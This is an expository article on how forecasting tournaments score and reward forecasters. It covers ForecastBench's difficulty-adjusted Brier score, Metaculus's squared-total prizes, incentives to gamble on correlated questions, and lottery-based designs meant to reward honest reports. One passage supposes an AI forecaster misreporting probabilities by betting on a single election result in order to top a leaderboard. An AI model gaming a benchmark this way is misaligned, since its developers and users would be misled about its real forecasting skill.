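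Statistical models offer another way to compare people who answered different questions. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues adapted a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty. An ability estimate from such a model isn't a weighted sum of proper scores, so the usual argument for honest reporting doesn't apply to it.

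When two forecasters share enough questions, the organisers can compare them on those alone. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a new AI forecaster on two rounds of ForecastBench and compared it with earlier systems. The new forecaster had a Brier Index of 73.3 over both rounds, while Grok 4.20, which had entered only the first, had 70.5. The second round was easier, which accounted for half of this 2.8-point gap. On the questions both had answered, the gap was 1.4 points and was not statistically significant.

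### Questions and missing answers in ForecastBench

ForecastBench has had to deal with most of these problems because it compares AI systems released years apart with superforecasters who took part once, in July 2024. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half from regularly updated datasets on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. Forecasters give one probability for each market question but up to eight for a dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

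In the first version, half of the questions in each round were combination questions about pairs of events, which needed four probabilities each instead of one. Each system made about 11,250 forecasts, or 250 × (1 + 4 + 8 + 32), of which 9,000 were for combination questions, according to conference slides by ForecastBench (2025). Karger and colleagues explain that the human forecasters got no combination questions because the forecasters' time was expensive and ordinary questions were the priority.

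The benchmark no longer included combination questions by its 2025 relaunch. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes rounds of 250 market and 250 dataset questions and gives no reason for the change. Honest reporting is still the best strategy without the combination questions, but the benchmark no longer directly rewards a system for knowing which events tend to happen together.

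The first version required AI systems to answer every question and treated a missing answer as an error. It filled in missing answers with 0.5 for dataset questions and with the due date's crowd forecast for market questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that the rule for market questions might seem too generous, but they didn't want systems to gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites.

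When a system left a market question blank, ForecastBench filled in the market price from the due date. The price it supplied to some systems was ten days older. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved market questions and found an average Brier penalty of 0.0767 for the due-date price and 0.0843 for the older one. If the older price was also less accurate in the early rounds, a system that could only copy the price it was given would have scored better by leaving the market questions blank. There is no sign that anyone exploited this, and Karger and colleagues report that the top models answered every question.

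ForecastBench now fills in 0.5 for missing answers and requires systems to answer at least 95% of questions to appear on the leaderboard. With the coverage rule alone, a system could still improve its score by skipping the hardest questions. Suppose it had an average penalty of 0.10 on 475 of 500 questions, and the other 25 were as unpredictable as coin tosses. Skipping those 25 would lower its mean penalty from 0.1075 to 0.10. Filling in 0.5 gives each skipped question a penalty of 0.25, the same as an honest answer would have received, so skipping them no longer lowers the mean.

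Another rule in ForecastBench's first version affected incentives only temporarily. Until a market question resolved, each forecast was scored by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. If a forecaster believed 0.3 while the market stayed at 0.6, the interim penalty was 0.09 for reporting 0.3 and zero for copying the market. The final score used the actual outcome, so only forecasters who cared about their interim ranking had a reason to copy.

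### The difficulty adjustment

Plain Brier scores worked while everyone answered the same questions. When ForecastBench began to compare entries from different rounds, the institute introduced a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*:

adjusted penalty = Brier penalty − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

A market question's difficulty is the Brier penalty of the market price on the due date. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.6 when the market is at 0.5, and another reports 0.85 on a different question when the market is at 0.9. Both events happen. The unadjusted penalties of 0.16 and 0.0225 make the second forecaster look far better. Subtracting the market's penalties of 0.25 and 0.01 shows that the first forecaster did 0.09 better than the market and the second did 0.0125 worse.

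Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a *two-way fixed-effects model*, which treats each penalty as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, plus noise. If superforecasters beat an older AI system by 0.04 on the questions they shared, and a newer system beat the older one by 0.03 on later questions, the model puts the superforecasters 0.01 ahead of the newer system. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through other systems. The accuracy of that comparison depends on those systems having stayed equally skilled. For this reason, ForecastBench stops using an AI system's forecasts to estimate difficulty once the system is more than a year past its training cutoff.

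Murphy points out that the adjustment doesn't affect whether a score is proper. This is exactly true for market questions, because the forecaster's report can't change the amount subtracted. On dataset questions, each entry slightly influences the estimated difficulty, but this hardly matters when there are hundreds of entries. If forecasters could choose their questions, the adjustment would lead them to look for ones where they disagreed with the market instead of easy ones. The coverage rule and the default of 0.5 give them little room to do this.

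The institute tested several ranking methods in a simulation where it knew the forecasters' true skill. Dominus reports the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

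Peer scores depend on who else answered, so an average forecaster looks good on questions that attracted weak rivals. This could explain part of the gap. The simulation supports using the adjustment to compare forecasters, but it does not test incentives. A method could rank forecasters correctly when they report honestly and still encourage them to report dishonestly.

### Two halves with equal weight

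ForecastBench calculates an average adjusted penalty for market questions and another for dataset questions, then takes the mean of the two. By August 2026, the superforecasters had results on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. Each market result therefore had about nine times the weight of each dataset result.

That ratio exaggerates the imbalance. The human question set had 200 questions, and Dominus counts 90 of them as market questions, so the 521 dataset results must come from at most 110 questions, each scored on several dates. Results from the same data series are probably correlated, so by the earlier reasoning about groups they should count for less. Per underlying question, market questions have about twice the weight of dataset questions.

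Weighting the two halves equally also gives every forecaster the same mix of question types. In the April 2026 leaderboard that Murphy reproduces, market questions made up about 10% of the superforecasters' results and 12% of the results for the leading AI system, made by Cassi AI. Pooling all the results would therefore have given market questions slightly more weight in the AI system's score than in the superforecasters'.

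Giving the dataset and market halves equal weight makes the total noisier, because the market scores are less precise. In April, the superforecasters' Brier Index had a 95% confidence interval of 62.6 to 65.2 on dataset questions and 76.3 to 85.8 on market questions. Good Judgment criticises the benchmark in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, partly because many dataset questions suit AI systems, which are good at finding base rates in long data series. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is about what the total should measure, which no calculation of noise can settle.

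The choice of halves affects comparisons and where entrants spend their effort, but not the best report on any question. The order of the calculation needs more care because, as Murphy notes, it can change the ranking. ForecastBench averages the two penalties and then converts the result to the Brier Index, while Murphy's experiments with the new forecaster average the two indices. Suppose one system has penalties of 0.04 and 0.16, and another has 0.09 and 0.105. The second has the lower mean penalty (0.0975 against 0.10), but the first has the higher average index (70.0 against 68.8) because the square root in the index gives extra credit for a very low penalty in one half.

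### Scores measured against the market

Because the adjustment subtracts the market's penalty, an entry's score on market questions measures its accuracy relative to the market price. Dominus reanalysed 423,396 resolved market forecasts this way in August 2026. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it significantly, with average penalties 0.022 and 0.017 below the market's. Both would pass a single test at the usual 5% level, which Dominus argues is the fair standard for them because other people had already singled them out.

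The test was harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. It compared entries with the price on the due date, while the price in the prompts was ten days older. Copying the price in the prompts would earn about 70.9 on the published index, at least as much as 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. Copying the due-date price would earn 72.3, at least as much as 239 of them.

Some systems come close to copying the market prices they are given. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models both with and without the price, and Dominus calculates that including it raised their index by a median of 15.7 points. The scoring rule works as it should when it rewards copying, because a system that knows nothing beyond the price should report the price. But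 readers who take a high market score as evidence of independent judgement will be misled, so Dominus wants the leaderboard to show the score that copying would earn.

The adjustment works best if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on hard and easy questions. Dominus found that when the market's penalty rose by 0.10, the average entry's penalty rose by only about 0.067. This suggests that the adjustment subtracts too much on hard questions and favors anyone who answered many of them, but caution alone can produce the same pattern. If the market's probability is 0.9 and a forecaster always answers 0.8, the market's penalty is 0.01 after a Yes and 0.81 after a No, while the forecaster's is 0.04 and 0.64. The forecaster seems to have an advantage on "hard" questions only because the market was confidently wrong on them.

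A second analysis avoids this problem by sorting questions by how close the market price was to 0.5, which is known in advance. The average entry again did best relative to the market when the price was least certain. The difference between the most and least certain groups of questions was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market, the difference was 0.013. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the flaw has almost no effect on their comparison with the market, which is the one that attracts the most attention.

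The published index also shifts over time because the average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back changes as new questions resolve. That average rose by about 37% between April and August 2026, and the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although their forecasts and their advantage over the market had not changed. Everyone's score includes the same constant, so the change doesn't affect the market ranking, but it does affect percentage comparisons. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', 0.059 against 0.039. With August's constant, the same gap of 0.02 would make the AI system's error about a third larger.

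In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi's system had become the first named AI system to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. It found no statistically significant difference between the two in overall accuracy, on market and dataset questions together (p = 0.41). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with a human result from 2024. The institute had already acknowledged this weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

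In the Metaculus contests, the professionals and the bots answer the same questions, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for question difficulty. Wilson reports that the bot team's average score against the professionals rose from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, where zero would be a tie. These scores are more direct evidence that the gap has nearly closed than any difficulty-adjusted comparison could be.

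## How prizes and rankings reward gambling on linked questions

Most tournaments reward forecasters for their rank. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster and paid for their travel to a conference. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that rewarding rank with one large prize attracts more attention and costs less to administer than making many small payments. But people competing for a prize want the best chance of beating everyone else, and the reports that give them that chance can differ from the ones with the best expected total score.

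### Scoring well and finishing first

The difference appears even with one question. Suppose two forecasters compete, and the first believes that an event has probability 0.8 while the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by their own estimate the first has a 0.2 chance of winning. Reporting 0.91 instead would make the first forecaster win whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 0.8. The exaggeration adds only 0.0121 to the first forecaster's expected Brier penalty.

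Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied a more general version in which forecasters care partly about their score and partly about beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, so people with well-calibrated beliefs can look overconfident. Readers who take the reports at face value will be misled, though they can correct for this if they know how strongly the forecasters are competing.

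A forecaster who is far ahead should do the opposite and report probabilities closer to everyone else's. Suppose there are 100 unrelated questions, and one forecaster knows that the likelier answer to each has probability 0.6, while everyone else reports 0.5. Under the Brier score, the informed forecaster wins with honest reports if no more than 44 questions go the unlikely way, which has a probability of about 82%. Reporting 0.55 instead raises that limit to 47 questions and the chance of winning to about 94%, although the expected total penalty is 0.25 higher.

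Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this incentive to hedge can persist however many questions there are, contradicting a common belief that honesty becomes the best strategy once a contest is long enough. They compare the incentive to those in sport, where a losing team tries long shots and a winning team slows the game down.

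### The hidden coin

Linked questions make gambling more effective because one guess about a shared cause moves many scores together. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin that determines the bias of a long series of flips. Each later flip has a 2/3 chance of landing heads if the hidden coin lands heads, and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails. The forecasters never see the hidden coin, so the honest report for each flip is 0.5.

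One forecaster reports 0.5 for every flip. A second bets that the hidden coin landed heads and always reports 2/3, while a third bets on tails and always reports 1/3. The table shows their expected logarithmic scores per flip, where higher is better.

| Report on every flip | Hidden coin is heads | Hidden coin is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
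| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but expects to come second whichever way the hidden coin landed. To finish first after 100 flips, the honest forecaster needs between 42 and 58 heads, and the chance of that is about 4%. With ten flips, the chance of finishing first is about 14%. Copying one of the gamblers would raise it to about 25%, if ties are broken at random.

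If the 100 flips were instead unrelated tosses of fair coins, the honest forecaster would finish first 91% of the time against the same two rivals, even though each forecaster's reports and expected total would be the same as before. Betting on heads lowers the expected total by about 5.9 over 100 flips in both cases. The gambler's gains and losses mostly cancel out when the flips are unrelated, but when the flips share a cause, the gambler either gains on most of them or loses on most of them, and half the time gains enough to beat an honest rival.

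The gamblers' reports are coherent, so they would pass a consistency check. Someone certain that the hidden coin had landed heads would honestly report the same 2/3 for every flip.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* uses a similar example, coin flips with biases of 1/4 and 3/4, to show that adding uncertain questions doesn't necessarily help. Each flip is uncertain even to someone who knows the bias, but the contest still depends mostly on one underlying event.

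### When ordinary contests are nearly honest

Ordinary contests don't always reward large distortions. Monroe and colleagues proved that two competing forecasters will report close to their beliefs if they are evenly matched and unsure enough about how their scores will compare. Roughly, each must think their chance of winning is between 20% and 80%.

This is because a single question then changes the total only slightly compared with the uncertainty about all the others. Over such a small range, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score, so the report with the best expected score also gives nearly the best chance of winning. As the uncertainty grows, the report most likely to win moves closer to the forecaster's belief.

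The proof assumes the events are independent. Someone who changes ten linked reports together can move the total much further, beyond the range where the linear approximation holds, and extra risk may help there. A long contest can also undermine the other condition, because a small difference in skill eventually makes one forecaster the clear favourite.

The incentive to exaggerate returns when more forecasters compete. With several good forecasters, each has to beat the best score among the rest, which will probably be high because at least one of them will be lucky. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect even the best forecasters to exaggerate in most real contests, though they have not proved it. They also conjecture that such a contest can still pick the best forecaster if it has enough questions, even when the reported forecasts are far from what anyone believes.

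*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the extreme case of a very large field in which all forecasters have the same beliefs and want to win. In an *equilibrium*, nobody can improve their chance of winning by changing only their own reports. Once the field is large enough, forecasters in any equilibrium with fixed reports give every question a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Each forecaster in effect picks one possible combination of answers, and the number who pick each combination is roughly proportional to its probability.

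Links between questions reduce the number of forecasters needed for this result. Ten unrelated coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely combinations, so the result requires more than 1,024 forecasters. If all ten questions must have the same answer, only two combinations are possible and three forecasters are enough. The reports are again coherent, but each one reveals almost nothing about what its forecaster believes. Recovering the probabilities would require looking at everyone's reports together, and the winner is simply someone who picked the right combination.

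Few real contests will look like this, because forecasters disagree with one another and don't know exactly how their rivals will behave. Still, the result suggests that forecasters who report 0 or 1 may not be careless or ignorant.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, trace the problem to noise in outcomes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a contest for a single prize could reward honesty if the organisers scored reports against the true probabilities instead of what happened, though organisers don't know those probabilities. Researchers have designed contests that remove or reduce the incentive to misreport, but Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used one.

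### What successful contestants did

Some forecasters have openly described playing to win. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf won a contest, run by the data science platform Kaggle, to forecast the US college basketball tournament. He beat more than 440 other competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, published by his employer, Battelle. Entrants gave a probability for every possible match. These questions were linked because a team that is stronger than people think is likely to do better than expected in all its games.

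Witkowski and colleagues quote Landgraf's account of the method, which combined a model of the games with a model of the other contestants' entries and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes. Landgraf simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times. *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces Landgraf's estimate that submitting the model's probabilities unchanged would have given a 15% chance of a top-five finish, compared with 25% for the optimised entry.

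Those numbers probably overstate the benefit of misreporting. The 25% was for an optimised pair of entries, which the rules allowed, so some of the gain may have come from having a second entry. Both figures are also estimates from Landgraf's own model, although that model predicted the fifth-place score well in 2016 and 2017.

Arfa (2015), whose team finished 79th out of 341 in the 2015 edition, had also noticed this incentive and advised entrants to "gamble more" by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. Arfa added that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this. Gambling should produce this pattern because it makes both very good and very bad totals more likely.

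The clearest example of a bet on a shared cause is Ryan Kupyn's winning entry in a contest about the events of 2022, in which 508 people answered 71 yes-or-no questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *who predicted 2022*, Kupyn explains that he thought other entrants were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. He also expected an invasion to affect inflation and the prices of shares and cryptocurrencies, so he gave higher probabilities on these linked questions than each warranted on its own.

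Kupyn saw this as a deliberately risky strategy, worthwhile because "last place was no worse than second". Kupyn also looked for outcomes that few other contestants would predict, since a correct guess is less useful if many rivals have made it too. Kupyn thought the entry would have done much worse than average if Russia had not invaded.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, admitted to being overconfident on purpose. The entry form told contestants that they had nothing to gain from dishonest predictions. In the form's pseudonym field, Stein-Perlman pointed out that this was false for anyone who cared about their chance of doing very well rather than their expected score.

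These accounts show that some skilled forecasters knowingly misreport to win, but not how common this is, because they come from people who did well, and hardly anyone interviews the gamblers who finish near the bottom. It's also unclear how much gambling contributed to Kupyn's win. Kupyn really did think an invasion was more likely than others did, which would have helped even without gambling, and also credited luck.

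### AI systems

No one has established whether AI forecasters gamble like this. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that, in September 2024, has to forecast political and economic events in 2025. An honest system would estimate each event's probability under a Republican and a Democratic victory, then average the two, weighted by each party's chance of winning. A system trying to top the leaderboard should instead pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain. They said in 2025 that it was unclear whether language models did this, since the models were not very consistent across answers.

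Gambling can affect a leaderboard even if no system is trying to win. Suppose two AI systems in the hidden-coin contest report 2/3 and 1/3 because of accidental biases, while a third reports 0.5. One of the two biased systems still comes first about 96% of the time. Developers who then adopt the leader will have selected a lucky bias, and its later forecasts will probably disappoint them. The more systems a benchmark compares, the more likely one of them is to have a bias that happens to match events.

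Repeating the test over a different period helps only if the shared cause has changed too. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend changing both the date from which the systems forecast and the date on which the questions resolve. A system that correctly guessed the result of the 2024 election would then benefit in only one of the periods.

### Prizes based on squared totals

A contest can reward gambling without giving the whole prize to the winner. *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, by Sylvain, describes the method Metaculus introduced in early 2024 for dividing prize money. Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and squares the total if it is positive. Each forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to that square. Totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 earn $762, $190 and $48 from a pool of $1,000, and anyone with a negative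 total gets nothing.

Metaculus wanted to reward the best forecasters without leaving too little for everyone else. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* explains that prizes proportional to a forecaster's total score would have spread the money too thinly. Prizes that grew exponentially with the total would have given almost everything to one person in a tournament with many questions. Metaculus considered an adjustment to prevent this, but the adjusted rule penalised skilled forecasters more heavily than others for joining late.

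When Metaculus applied the squared rule to past tournaments, the best forecaster received 21% of the prize money on average and the top ten received 73%. Under the previous system, the figures were 41% and 61%. With peer scores, adding a question so easy that everyone gives the same answer would not change the prizes. Sylvain's five criteria for choosing between the options did not include honest reporting.

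The announcement included this advice for forecasters: "To maximize your Total Score, always predict your honest belief." This is correct for the total score, but the prize depends on the square of the total, and squaring rewards risk. A forecaster who is certain to score 500 has a squared total of 250,000. One who is equally likely to score 300 or 700 has the same expected total, but an average squared total of 290,000.

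Linked questions let forecasters take such risks. Suppose a tournament includes ten questions that must all have the same answer, and a forecaster will earn 500 points from the other questions. Everyone believes that Yes has a probability of 0.5, and all the other forecasters report 0.5. If this forecaster honestly reports 0.5 too, they earn a peer score of zero on each of the ten questions, so their total is 500 and its square is 250,000.

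If the forecaster reports 0.7 on all ten, each question earns about 34 points after a Yes and loses about 51 after a No, so the total is either 836 or −11. The expected total falls from 500 to 413, but the average squared total, with the negative total counted as zero, is about 350,000. On ten unrelated questions, the same reports would also lower the expected total to 413, but the average squared total would be only about 188,000, so gambling would cost the forecaster money.

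The weight of the group determines whether the gamble pays. Let T be the total from other questions and W the combined weight of the linked group, and suppose the forecaster agrees with the field that Yes has probability p. Moving every report in the group by a small amount d lowers the expected total by about

50Wd² / [p(1 − p)]

and gives the total a variance of about

10,000W²d² / [p(1 − p)].

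The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. The average squared total therefore changes by about

100Wd² / [p(1 − p)] × (100W − T).

A small gamble helps if T is less than 100W. With 500 points from elsewhere, it helps only if the linked group has a combined weight of more than five. For unrelated questions with a weight of 1, the variances add up, so small gambles help only if T is below 100, however many questions there are.

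Larger gambles can be worthwhile at lower weights because a negative total is no worse than zero. The table compares three combined weights for the ten questions. The first gives each question full weight, the second uses the Metaculus formula for groups of logically related questions, and the third counts the group as one question.

| Report on all ten | Expected total, weight 10 | Average squared total, weight 10 | Average squared total, weight 3.1 | Average squared total, weight 1 |
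|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 500 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.60 | 480 | 271,000 | 248,000 | 248,000 |
| 0.70 | 413 | 350,000 | 241,000 | 243,000 |
| 0.99 | −1,114 | 700,000 | 255,000 | 167,000 |

With full weights, reporting 0.99 nearly triples the average squared total but makes the expected total strongly negative. A forecaster who reports 0.7 already loses everything after a No, so a more extreme report does no further harm in that case and improves the result after a Yes. The Metaculus formula makes moderate gambles unprofitable but leaves a small gain from the most extreme one. Counting the group as one question removes that gain too.

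Even a low group weight doesn't make honesty exactly optimal when the forecaster disagrees with the field. The squared prize then works like an outcome-dependent weight, because an extra point is worth more to someone who already has a high total. As long as the total stays positive, the best report is

pA / [pA + (1 − p)B],

where A is the total the forecaster expects if the answer is Yes and B the total if it is No. Both include the points from the question itself. Someone who believes 0.6 when the field reports 0.5 expects a higher total after a Yes, so A is larger than B and the best report is above 0.6. With 500 points from elsewhere and a weight of 1, it is about 0.62. The average squared total rises by only about 0.04%, so few people would bother. At 3,000 points the best report is about 0.603.

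All these calculations hold the other forecasters' claims on the prize pool constant. But a forecaster's own claim is part of the sum that divides the pool, so doubling it less than doubles the prize. This matters little when the forecaster's share is small. If everyone else's squared totals add up to 10 million, reporting 0.7 on ten fully weighted questions raises the forecaster's expected share from 2.4% to 3.3%. If they add up to 1 million, the same gamble raises it only from 20% to 20.6%, although reporting 0.99 would still raise it to 29%. Rivals who make the same bet also reduce the gain, because their claims grow at the same time.

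Forecasters with low totals usually have the strongest incentive to gamble. For a leader with 3,000 points, a small gamble would raise the expected prize only if the linked questions had a combined weight of more than 30. Someone with no points has nothing to lose, so any gamble that might produce a positive total raises their expected prize.

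## Paying forecasters and picking winners without rewarding gambling

A prize for first place rewards gambling on linked questions because it doesn't rise steadily with the score. Organisers can fix this by making the payment, or the chance of winning a prize, increase linearly with a proper total score. But this gives the best forecaster only a small advantage over the rest.

### Payment in proportion to the score

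Suppose a forecaster earns 1 minus the Brier penalty in points on each question, and the organisers pay $1 per point. The expected payment is then highest when every report is honest, however closely the questions are linked. A forecaster who cares only about expected payment, and not about something else such as a place on a public leaderboard, therefore does best by reporting honestly.

The main drawback is the cost. On 50 questions, someone who always reports 0.5 earns $37.50, while a perfect forecaster earns $50. With 100 forecasters, the organisers could owe up to $5,000, and forecasters could earn most of that without knowing anything about the questions.

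The organisers could instead pay $4 per point, minus $3, so that a report of 0.5 earns nothing and a perfect one still earns $1. But a confident mistake would then cost the forecaster $3, and few volunteers would agree to pay. Counting negative totals as zero would bring back the reward for gambling. Giving each forecaster a starting sum that covers the worst possible total keeps reports honest, but it also brings back the cost. Under the logarithmic score, no sum is large enough unless the organisers refuse extreme reports.

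A fixed budget is possible if forecasters are competing for shares of it. Witkowski and colleagues use a formula adapted from earlier work by Kilgour and Gerchak. With n forecasters, each one's share is

(1/n) × (1 + own average points − average points of the others).

The shares always add up to 1, and none can be negative because average points lie between 0 and 1. A forecaster's report affects only their own points, so honesty is still best, but the incentive is weak. If 100 forecasters share $10,000, someone whose average penalty is 0.05 lower than everyone else's gets $105 instead of $100. Reporting ten percentage points away from one's beliefs on every question costs $1.

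Dividing each forecaster's points by the sum of everyone's points would also use up the budget exactly, but it isn't proper. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.5 and knows that the only rival will report 1. If the outcome is No, the rival has no points and the first forecaster gets the whole budget, whether they reported 0.5 or 0.8. The choice between those reports affects their share only if the outcome is Yes, and then the higher report earns more. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 therefore raises their expected share from 71% to 74%.

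### One question at random

Proportional payment can still distort incentives if forecasters dislike risk. The table shows the best report for a forecaster whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the money they receive and who believes that each of ten events has probability 0.7. It covers three ways of paying, first when the events are unrelated and then when all ten must have the same answer.

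| Payment | Ten unrelated questions | Ten questions with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Money for every question | 0.695 | 0.653 |
| Money for one question drawn at random | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| A chance of one fixed prize | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Good and bad luck mostly cancel across unrelated questions, so the forecaster has little risk to avoid. But when the questions share an answer, the forecaster moves every report towards 0.5 to protect against one large loss. These reports are still coherent, so a consistency check won't detect the change.

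Experimental economists have the same problem when they pay people both for their decisions in a game and for predicting what others will do. In *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people hedge. Their first experiment, with 60 participants in London, used a prisoner's dilemma in which the chance to hedge was hard to spot, and they found no sign of hedging.

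A second experiment, in Copenhagen, made the opportunity to hedge obvious. Each player chose one of two actions and guessed which one a partner would choose. Matching the partner paid the same amount as guessing correctly, so choosing one action and guessing the other guaranteed one of the two payments, but not both. Someone with the square-root attitude to money prefers that guarantee unless they are more than about 71% sure what the partner will do. Many players did hedge, and some of those who didn't said they expected their partners to hedge. Tournament forecasters who never think about the links between questions probably resemble the London group, but those who look for ways to exploit a scoring rule don't.

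Blanco and colleagues tried to prevent hedging by paying participants for only one task, drawn at random. A good result on one task couldn't make up for a bad result on another, because participants never received both payments. This reduced hedging, but a few participants still split their answers because they preferred a known 50% chance of being paid to an unknown one.

Healy, Azrieli and Chambers give the theoretical case for this method in *Incentives in Experiments*. Assuming only that people never choose a gamble when a clearly better one is available, they prove that paying for one randomly chosen problem is essentially the only way to make people answer each problem as if they faced no others. In an example from Ohio State University, someone who hates risk may choose a risky stock over a safe treasury bill every time if every choice is paid, because a portfolio of many stocks can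 be fairly safe.

A risk-averse person who answers each question as if it were the only one still shades the report away from their true belief and towards 0.5, which is why the second row of the table shows 0.653 in both columns. For unrelated questions, drawing one at random even makes the distortion worse.

### Lottery tickets

Organisers can remove both problems by paying forecasters in chances to win a fixed prize. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) describes the method for a single forecast. The organisers draw a random number between 0 and 1 and award the prize if it is higher than the forecaster's penalty. If a forecaster reports 0.6 and the event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.16, so the forecaster wins with probability 0.84. In a tournament, the organisers first draw one question at random and then the number, so the chance of winning is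 1 minus the average penalty.

If a forecaster can only win the prize or get nothing, a cautious person has no intermediate payment to aim for. Everyone who wants the prize therefore wants the highest chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. This works only if each forecaster competes for a single prize. If every question had its own prize, forecasters could hedge again by giving up a chance of winning many prizes for a better chance of winning a few.

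The method also can't cancel stakes outside the tournament. Someone who would lose their job in a recession might overstate the probability of a recession to improve their chance of winning the prize if one happens. Blanco and colleagues cite a proof by Karni and Safra that honest reports can't be guaranteed when forecasters have outside stakes like this.

People report their beliefs less truthfully under lottery-based scores than the theory predicts. When Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, gave participants clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the centre. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

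In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson also asked people to choose directly among the incentives the rule offers, and most didn't pick the one that is best in theory. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed that reports lean towards the centre, although it reanalysed the original data instead of testing new people. An online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which 190researchblog summarises in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, suggests that such schemes don't always produce better data than asking people what they think.

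These error rates may not apply to regular tournament forecasters, who have longer to learn a rule than people in a laboratory. Still, the incentive is easy to miss, because reporting ten percentage points away from one's belief lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point. Organisers who use lottery tickets should probably begin by telling forecasters that honest reports give them the best chance of winning, and offer the formula to those who want it.

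### Event lotteries

Paying every forecaster in lottery tickets could require many prizes. If there is only one prize, forecasters have to compete for it, and Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy without some element of chance.

With a single yes-or-no question, if the rivals' reports are fixed and the rules involve no chance, a report either always wins, never wins, wins only after a Yes or wins only after a No. Among any five different reports, at least two therefore win in exactly the same cases, so a forecaster who believes one of them has no reason to submit it rather than the other.

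Their first design, Event Lotteries Forecasting or ELF, turns the formula for sharing a budget into a lottery. On each question, a forecaster's chance is

(1/n) × (1 + own points − average points of the others).

Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. The answer to the first is Yes and the answer to the second is No.

| Forecaster | First report | Chance on first question | Second report | Chance on second question | Average chance |
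|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 42.8% | 0.4 | 32.3% | 37.6% |
| B | 0.6 | 36.8% | 0.1 | 39.8% | 38.3% |
| C | 0.3 | 20.3% | 0.5 | 27.8% | 24.1% |

On the first question, A scores 0.96 points, B scores 0.84 and C scores 0.51. The average of B's and C's scores is 0.675, so A's chance of winning on that question is (1 + 0.96 − 0.675)/3, or 42.8%. ELF picks one of the two questions at random and then draws the winner using the chances for that question, so each forecaster's overall chance is the average in the last column.

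That average is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the forecaster's own total, minus an amount they can't affect. So honesty is the best strategy however the questions are correlated, even if the forecaster thinks the rivals know more. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, with one question and two forecasters, no contest that rewards honesty picks the better forecaster more often than this one, under mild conditions.

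With many forecasters, however, ELF is close to a plain lottery. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster facing 99 people who are always certain and wrong would win only 2% of the time. The method also needs a bounded score. Under the same mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest reporting can always favour the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic score.

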